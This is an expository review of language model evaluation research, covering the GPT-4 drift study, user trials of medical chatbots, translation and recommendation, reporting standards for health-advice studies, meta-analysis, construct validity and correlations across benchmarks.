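The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Confino (2023) covered the study for Fortune under a headline about ChatGPT falling from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem". Many readers concluded that GPT-4 could no longer do mathematics.

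Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), researchers at Princeton University, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test containing only primes. They tried 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30 and found that GPT-4 had called almost every number prime in March and almost every number composite in June. They argued that it was guessing both times and that only its usual answer had changed.

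Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and the March version still scored 84.0%. This score does not settle the objection, because the composites included even numbers and multiples of 5. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A program that called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without testing any other factor. In one published answer that fits this explanation, the March version stated that 4323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1441 = 4323.

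Happy numbers are harder to explain away, because the last digit doesn't give the answer. Here the instruction to reason step by step made the difference:

| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only for the answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Asked to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

When asked to reason, the March version wrote more than 2,000 characters per answer, and the June version wrote ten characters. Both versions did about equally badly without written steps, so the June version had stopped following the instruction that made the March version good at this task. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model acquires its abilities in the long first stage of training, which companies rarely repeat, and that later adjustments mostly change which abilities it displays. That is a plausible reading of the table, but neither team reports a prompt that got the June version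 to write out its steps, so the results don't establish that it could still solve the problems.

The evidence for lost ability is much weaker in programming. Chen and colleagues had asked for "the code only", but the June version added marks that make code display neatly in a chat window, and the judging program rejected answers containing them. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. This doesn't establish that it had become better at programming, because the test had only 50 problems and the unpaired margin of error on the 18-point gain is about 19 points.

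Formatting also helped GPT-4 on one test. Its score on questions that required combining several facts from Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The surrounding software expected answers in a fixed format, which the March version often didn't use. In one case, that version found the right answer but the software returned an error message.

The original finding still shows that a service with an unchanged name behaved very differently after three months, by far more than chance would explain. This matters to anyone whose software depends on ChatGPT's answers, whether or not the model could still do the task with another prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. However, the finding does not establish that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics or programming in general.

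### Repeating a study after the model has gone

At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions available for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Versions available only in the chat window, such as those of December 2022, had no fixed name that a researcher could request later. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat most of the early ChatGPT experiments as the teams ran them.

Running the old prompts on a current model tests only the current model. If it succeeds where the early ChatGPT failed, the early study may still have been right. For the same reason, some odd results will probably stay unexplained. One is ChatGPT's very low score for translating English into Romanian in the first translation study, unless someone still has the 50 translations.

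Models with downloadable weights are easier to check because a researcher can keep a copy. Atil and colleagues got identical results when they repeatedly ran a small Llama model on their own computers with the usual speed optimisations switched off. This repeatability is a good reason to include such a model in a study of ChatGPT, though it can't replace testing ChatGPT itself.

When a model is closed, later readers depend on what the researchers wrote down. A report should give the exact model version, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and the dates of the test. It should also give the full prompts, the temperature and other settings, how the team chose the test items, and how many times it ran each one.

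The model's raw output for every item is the most valuable record, because other people can use it to correct a faulty scoring program, run a paired test against another system or look for answers that the researchers misread. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses. Narayanan and Kapoor used them to check the step-by-step answers about prime numbers, and thanked the team for making its experiments easy to reproduce.

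## Trials with people using the chatbot

In nearly all the studies so far, a researcher wrote the prompt and scored the chatbot's reply. In ordinary use, the person decides what to ask, what to leave out and whether to follow the answer, so the result depends on both the person and the model. Interpreting that result requires three scores on the same tasks: the model alone, the person without the model, and the person with it. If the person scores higher with the model than without it, the model helped. If the person with the model scores lower than the model alone, something went wrong in how they worked together.

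### Ten medical cases

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected all three scores for medical advice. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented cases, such as gallstones or a bleed around the brain, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

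The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of the cases directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right action | With a user: a relevant condition came up in the conversation |
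|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to at most about 48% of cases.

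The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often when talking with a participant than when given the full text, and many participants didn't use it even when the models mentioned one. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, so in at least half of the failures the participant had seen a right answer but not given it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants wrote down, 38.7% were on the list, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

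The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two users who both had a stiff neck, a bad headache and pain from light. GPT-4o told one of them that it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room. It told the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a known warning sign of a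 bleed around the brain, though Bean and colleagues call the two messages very similar. GPT-4o did not ask the first user how the pain began, as a doctor probably would have.

These failures were hard to predict from exam scores. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from the medical exam benchmark MedQA. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching case right.

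### Criticisms and later trials

Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, said in the same news report that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model in the study and that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions could help fill in missing information, but they wouldn't necessarily help users choose among the chatbot's suggestions.

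Better scores for newer models don't solve the main problem the study found either. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of American licensing-exam questions correctly, but the models in the trial already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when tested alone.

The models were weak at choosing the right action even when tested without users. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, still had this weakness in one test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases and found that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For example, it recognised strokes but advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. The test didn't involve users, so it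 can't show whether they would have followed the advice.

The largest later study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), had 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app describe their real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four kept asking for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if its first five diagnoses included the one the person reported from a doctor. The accuracy of these four versions was on average about 28% higher than that of the user-led version. The two that chose their own questions were right 72% of the time, and the two that worked from a doctor's standard questions were right 78% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

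This is good evidence that an interview recovers information that users would otherwise leave out. It doesn't contradict Bean and colleagues, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the person believed or did afterwards. Participants could also report a diagnosis at the start of the study, and those who already had one may have known which symptoms to mention.

Users with medical training have gained much more in some trials. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases of joint and immune diseases. The top diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time for students with a language model and 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of the others were. Medical students know better than laypeople which findings matter and whether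 a suggested diagnosis fits those findings.

Training doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. Bean and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that using a model made doctors more accurate but also led them to trust it too much.

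### The same exam questions with and without a user

Medical advice might be a special case, but *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people using a chatbot on ordinary benchmark questions. The study took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. It gave them to two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and to paid participants with and without a model. Participants could phrase their requests to the model however they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

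When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the lead shrank to nine points, or to five if the users had first tried the question themselves. Users often made GPT-4o's results worse by leaving out part of a problem, but they caught some of Llama's more frequent mistakes. A company choosing between the two models by benchmark score would have overestimated how much its users would gain from the stronger one.

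The models did help participants, who answered each question first alone and then with a model: 54% of their wrong answers became right, and 10% of their right answers became wrong. But only 34% of conversations matched benchmark conditions, with the user entering the question almost word for word and accepting the reply.

Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 trials without a user. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. Most of these failures therefore came from how people asked, whereas in the medical study at least half came after the chatbot had given a right answer. The exam questions had four fixed options to check a reply against, which probably made a good answer easier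 to recognise.

### Translators with weaker and stronger models

A professional translator can give a chatbot the whole text and judge the translation it produces. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested 300 translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text without help and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded the results from 1 to 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a two-dollar bonus.

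| | Without a model | With any model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 601 seconds | 414 seconds |
| Average grade | 4.51 | 4.71 |

The models cut translation time by 31%, but the evidence that they improved quality is weaker. Without adjustment, the difference in grades could easily be due to chance. After Merali adjusted for the language and the text, the gain was 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.10, which is harder to attribute to chance. Only 108 of the 1,500 translations in this comparison came from people without a model, so the time saved is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87 to 287 seconds. The true interval is probably wider, because each translator did several texts.

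The comparison between models uses far more data. Stronger models produced better results for their users. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with a 12.3% fall in the time taken and a 0.25-point rise in the grade. Translators who had been slow on the first text saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while those who had been fast saved 4.9%. Merali calls the two groups low-skilled and high-skilled, but some translators may have been slow because they were careful.

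Merali's comparison doesn't include the models' unedited translations, so it can't show how much the translators improved them. The yearly translation competition scores mostly unedited output, so an employer can't tell from a model's rank how many minutes it saves. Merali's texts also took only about ten minutes each, and long documents require other work, such as keeping terms consistent.

### Asking ChatGPT for books and jobs

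Tests on past purchases can't show whether a person would have liked a suggestion, so it helps to ask them. In *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 paid participants use a system built on ChatGPT to choose five books and five jobs. Half of them saw a suggested first message, which told ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time and adapt its suggestions to the answers. Afterwards, participants rated the system from 1 to 5.

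| Quality rated | Own words only | With a suggested message |
|---|---|---|
| Explains its suggestions | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Adapts to the user | 3.35 | 3.84 |
| Is easy to use | 3.92 | 4.27 |
| Is transparent | 3.94 | 4.29 |

The result for adapting to the user is less certain than the others because its published statistical test contains an error. The suggested message also made job recommendations seem more accurate but book recommendations seem less accurate. Some participants noticed that ChatGPT had recommended books that don't exist.

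People given the suggested message sent an average of 113 words per task, compared with 46 in the other group. The suggested message is 68 words long, which accounts for the whole difference. Its benefit therefore probably came from telling ChatGPT to conduct an interview rather than from getting people to write more.

These ratings measure how the conversation felt. The participants hadn't read the books or applied for the jobs when they gave the ratings, and they had no other recommender to compare with ChatGPT. The study is useful to someone designing such a system, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT recommends better than the trained systems that beat it in tests using past purchases.

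### What people ask ChatGPT for

The early benchmarks mostly had ChatGPT label texts, pick out names or answer questions with one recorded answer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025) gives a much better picture of what people want from it, based on OpenAI's records. It covers consumer use up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

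The early tests included tasks close to translation and everyday factual questions, but few close to practical guidance, because good advice depends on the person and there is no reference answer to score it against. Health is a large part of this gap. Breda and colleagues cite 2026 research in which health and wellness made up more than a quarter of personal guidance conversations on one platform.

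The older tasks can still be important despite this mismatch. A company sorting 100,000 customer reviews would normally send them through the API, and such requests don't appear in a study of consumer conversations. The early sentiment tests may matter more to that company than to anyone using the chat window.

Usage counts are also weak evidence of quality. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports more than 18 billion messages a week from 700 million people, or about 26 each. People evidently find the chatbot worth returning to, but someone who rewords a question three times because the replies are poor sends more messages than someone who gets a good answer at once. The counts also don't distinguish a person who follows bad medical advice from one who follows good advice, and the person with bad advice may not find out for some time that it was bad.

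### When scores and user results agree

A benchmark score is most likely to carry over to people using the chatbot when the prompt can contain the whole task and the user can recognise a good answer. Both were true of Merali's translators, and the stronger models helped them more. In the medical trial, users had to work out which symptoms mattered and choose among diagnoses they couldn't check. When tested alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99% of cases, but its users did worse than people with a search engine.

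It isn't clear in which direction the trials' invented cases bias the result. A person in real pain may describe it more fully than someone paid £2.25 to imagine it, or may be too frightened to describe it well. There were also only ten cases, so even 600 responses per group can't show how people would fare with other illnesses.

The delay between testing and publication is a harder problem. Bean and colleagues released their results in April 2025, about six months after collecting the data, and OpenAI had replaced the model by the time the journal version appeared in February 2026. The finding that users leave out symptoms may well hold for chatbots after GPT-4o, but the size of the loss has to be measured again for each one.

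Simulated users would make these trials quicker. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, and the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. Its results also did not predict which cases people would find hard. Chang and colleagues trained their simulator on real conversations, which raised its correlation with the results of GPT-4o's users from 0.41 to 0.63 on new questions, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's score alone. Much of the variation between questions was still unexplained. Training such a simulator also takes thousands of conversations with real people, and people may talk differently to a new chatbot.

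## Reviews of the studies and what their tasks measure

Reviewers who read many studies can count how often researchers left out details readers need, such as the model version. Some of the most detailed counts come from medicine, where ChatGPT became a popular research subject within months of its release.

### Versions, prompts and patients

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 137 studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. The studies come from a search run in October 2023, and 135 of them tested ChatGPT.

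| What the study reported | Studies, of 137 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of the model version | 1 | 0.7% |
| Temperature | 2 | 1.5% |
| Date of the test | 54 | 39.4% |
| Full prompts | 93 | 67.9% |
| Full replies | 65 | 47.4% |
| Blinding of the people who graded the replies | 16 | 11.7% |

The top row makes the reporting look a little worse than it was, because 59 of the ChatGPT studies at least specified whether they used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Researchers who used the chat window had no temperature setting to report, but they could still have reported the date and the prompt.

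The grading is a bigger problem than the missing details. In 89 of the studies (65%), the investigators judged the chatbot's replies by their own opinion and cited no guideline or other reference. A score of 80% in such a study means that those doctors judged 80% of the answers to be good.

Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 evaluations of language models in health care for the journal JAMA. Only 5% used real patient data, according to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. According to Stanford HAI, such evaluations usually use a mix of exam questions, written cases and questions from experts.

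Newer reviews of single specialties found higher shares of studies using real patient data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 24.1% of 187 studies used such data, and another 25.7% did not include enough detail to tell. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 32% of 31 studies did. The reviews cover different years and may define patient data differently, so they don't establish a trend.

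Researchers have good reason to avoid real patient records, since sending them to a company's chatbot can breach privacy. But a written case is usually tidier than a real one, because its writer has already done part of a doctor's work by deciding which findings matter and leaving out most of the rest.

### A critical review of the language studies

Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, examined the whole process of testing a model, from choosing a benchmark to scoring the replies. The review criticises the broad studies of 2023, including the 140-task test of ChatGPT that Laskar had led, for using a single prompt and not explaining the choice. This is slightly unfair to Kocoń and colleagues, who tried new prompts on four of their 25 tasks.

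The review takes its figures on reporting from Balloccu and colleagues' survey of 212 papers. Prompts were available for 90.6% of the papers and code for 53.3%, but only 29.3% gave the model version.

The review also helps explain a disagreement between two of the 2023 studies. ChatGPT's score for summarizing chat conversations fell when Qin and colleagues set a word limit, but rose when Laskar's team set one. In 2024 the reviewers tried both teams' prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The limit helped all three models when it used the wording from Laskar's team, but Qin and colleagues' wording didn't help either GPT model. The two teams had therefore probably measured the effects of their particular wordings, and neither result is strong evidence about length limits in general.

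Automatic scoring was another weak point. On many tasks in the 140-task study, automatic scores differed by more than 10% from scores checked with human help. Some of the errors came from outdated gold labels, because the right answer to a question about the world can change after annotators record it.

### What a pooled accuracy describes

Researchers often use a meta-analysis to combine the results of many small, conflicting studies into one figure. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Medical Responses*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 60 studies from the first five months of 2023 and pooled the results of 17. ChatGPT's pooled accuracy was 56%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 60%.

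In its simplest form, the method they used takes a weighted average of the studies' accuracies p:

pooled accuracy = sum of (wᵢ × pᵢ) / sum of wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the variance in study i's result that comes from using a limited number of questions, and τ² is the variance among the accuracies the studies would have found with unlimited questions. If τ² is large, small studies count almost as much as big ones. I² estimates how much of the variation between the results is more than chance would produce. Wei and colleagues found an I² of 87%, so most of the variation came from real differences between the studies.

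The narrow interval shows only how precisely the researchers know the average of such studies. Assuming the studies are about equal in size, the published figures imply that a new study of the same kind could produce a result anywhere between about 37% and 75%.

The 56% also combines results from different models, so it doesn't describe any system that a person could use. If one team tested GPT-3.5 and got 55%, and another tested GPT-4 and got 85%, pooling the results would give about 70%, which is wrong for both models. Of the 60 studies that Wei and colleagues reviewed, some tested GPT-3.5, some GPT-4 and some an older model, and 20 gave neither the version nor the date. The questions came from exam banks, websites and the researchers themselves. Forty-one studies did not report whether each question was asked in a separate conversation.

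The studies also scored open-ended answers on different scales, including 0 to 2 and 0 to 6, which Wei and colleagues could not combine. They pooled only the multiple-choice studies, which was sensible but excluded most of the studies whose questions resembled a patient's.

Wei and colleagues found no significant difference between versions, probably because few studies had used GPT-4 and so many didn't name a version. A later meta-analysis found a very large one. Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, pooled results from 41 studies of questions on basic medical science:

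| OpenAI models | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2% to 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4% to 85.0% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0% to 91.9% |

The version of ChatGPT explained about 55% of the variation between results. No other feature examined, such as the source of the questions, explained more than 3%. Pooled figures are much more useful when calculated separately for each version, and averaging over many question sets then reduces the effect of any one odd set.

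In the study by Cheverko and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 81.9% of questions correctly and the oldest models 59.3%, so its accuracy was about 1.4 times theirs. They write that GPT-4 was about three times as likely to answer correctly, but three is the ratio of the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones.

### A checklist for health-advice studies

In August 2025, Huo and colleagues published the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a reporting guideline with a checklist for researchers to complete and attach to health-advice studies. One item in *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed example, is for stating where readers can find the study's data, code and model parameters.

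Some researchers have begun to use the CHART guideline. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, an October 2026 study of questions about visual field defects, cites it as a reason for recording model identifiers, test dates and prompts from the start. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which covers vegetarian and vegan nutrition, reports the same details and the test location. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* warns against treating its results as a permanent ranking of the underlying models. These examples do not show what share of new studies follow the guideline.

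*Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* attaches the checklist and lists its prompts, but it tested five models on only 20 questions each, with one reply per question. With so few questions, chance alone could easily reorder models of similar quality. The checklist lets readers see this problem, but completing it doesn't make the ranking more reliable.

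### From film reviews to understanding emotion

A study can be reported perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose again that ChatGPT gives the recorded label for 87% of 1,000 film reviews, and that a headline says it "understands emotion". Getting from the score to the headline takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence:

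| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It gave the recorded label for 87% of these reviews | The replies and the scoring rule |
| It would do about as well on other film reviews | A random sample, a margin of error, several prompts and a check for leaked reviews |
| It can tell praise from criticism in ordinary writing | Tests on other subjects, with sarcasm and mixed opinions |
| It can recognise emotions | Tests with labels such as fear, grief and relief |
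| It understands emotion | A definition of understanding, and tests of what follows from it, such as predicting how a person will feel and why |

The tasks in the third and fourth rows measure different things. A review that reads "It terrified me and I'm going again tomorrow" is positive, but the emotion is fear. A system could correctly label every such review as positive without being able to name any emotion.

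This step matters because performance on one task may not predict performance on another. In the early studies, ChatGPT did very well on film reviews but poorly on the emotions in Reddit comments.

The claim that ChatGPT can't recognise emotions also needs support, and its poor result on the Reddit data is weak evidence for it because the labels are doubtful. Experts accepted most of the ChatGPT answers they checked that disagreed with those labels.

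Some checks from psychology would help show what a benchmark measures. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. A test may be measuring vocabulary if a program that only counts words does as well as ChatGPT, as happened with forum posts about suicide.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that researchers historically designed benchmarks to compare methods on practical applications, although some hoped to measure general intelligence. The habit of treating scores as measures of ability doesn't come from that original purpose, since people can choose the better of two review classifiers without knowing whether either one understands anything.

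### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmark creators supported such steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. They narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a language model benchmark, using keywords, screening by GPT-4o mini and human review. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

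- 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The last figure is generous, because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

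Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define the ability they want to test, keep other abilities from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should state the limits of any reused data, prepare for leaked items, use statistics to compare models, and study the models' errors. Finally, they should argue explicitly that the test is valid.

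In one of their examples, the questions come from a school competition that bans calculators, so the numbers are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these questions wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

They also apply the recommendations to the GSM8K dataset and judge it generally valid for school mathematics questions, but less clearly valid for "logical reasoning", because solving the problems also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest measuring how much each problem depends on each skill, and having the model give its answer as an expression that the scoring program calculates, so that an arithmetic error isn't mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

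### Scores that rise together

Despite these criticisms, there is strong evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than performance on the test itself. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

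Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each model a single number for its capability. They assumed that a model with capability C scores as follows on a benchmark with difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

If C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

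They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The capability number also accounted for 85% of the variation in a measure outside the formula, the length of tasks that a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. The median for single benchmarks was 62%.

This agreement is good evidence that a model's score on one test indicates how it compares with other models overall. The cause of the agreement is less certain. Epoch AI points out that its correlations depend on the range of models included. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, just as six-year-olds score below sixteen-year-olds in both spelling and long jump. Rankings might agree less among models released within a few months of each other.

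Researchers have borrowed factor analysis from psychology to look for a few abilities that explain scores on many benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the main factor in such an analysis appeared to be a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that treated size separately fitted the results better and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately. Studies also disagree on the number of factors; one found three and another only one, according to the *ADELE technical blog*.

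Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks correlate. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same correlations. Epoch AI found some evidence for separate work in a second, weaker pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did well at carrying out tasks with software but less well at vision and advanced mathematics.

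### From many models to one task

A correlation across models describes their order, and a person with a task to do needs to know the level. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Film reviews labelled correctly | Emotions named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 85% | 15% |
| C | 90% | 20% |
| D | 95% | 25% |

The correlation is perfect, so you can tell from the film reviews which model is best at naming emotions. But that model still gets three out of four wrong, which you couldn't tell from the first column and the correlation alone.

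Ho and colleagues' formula has the same limit. Predicting a score requires the benchmark's difficulty, D, which researchers can estimate only after testing some models on that benchmark. The formula therefore can't predict scores on a task that no model has been tested on, such as sorting one clinic's letters by urgency.

Real correlations are also far from perfect. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two models picked at random will rank in the opposite order on the other benchmark about 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and they found clear exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images.

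Models can also swap places between tests that seem to measure the same thing. Laskar and colleagues note that the open model Qwen2 was far ahead of LLaMA-3, another open model, on one programming benchmark but behind it on another. They also compared two organisations' versions of the MMLU exam questions and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth of six models on one and last on the other.

In the tests by Kocoń and colleagues, GPT-4 beat the earlier ChatGPT model on the tasks about meaning but not on labeling emotions in Reddit comments, so upgrading would not have helped a user who wanted better emotion labels.
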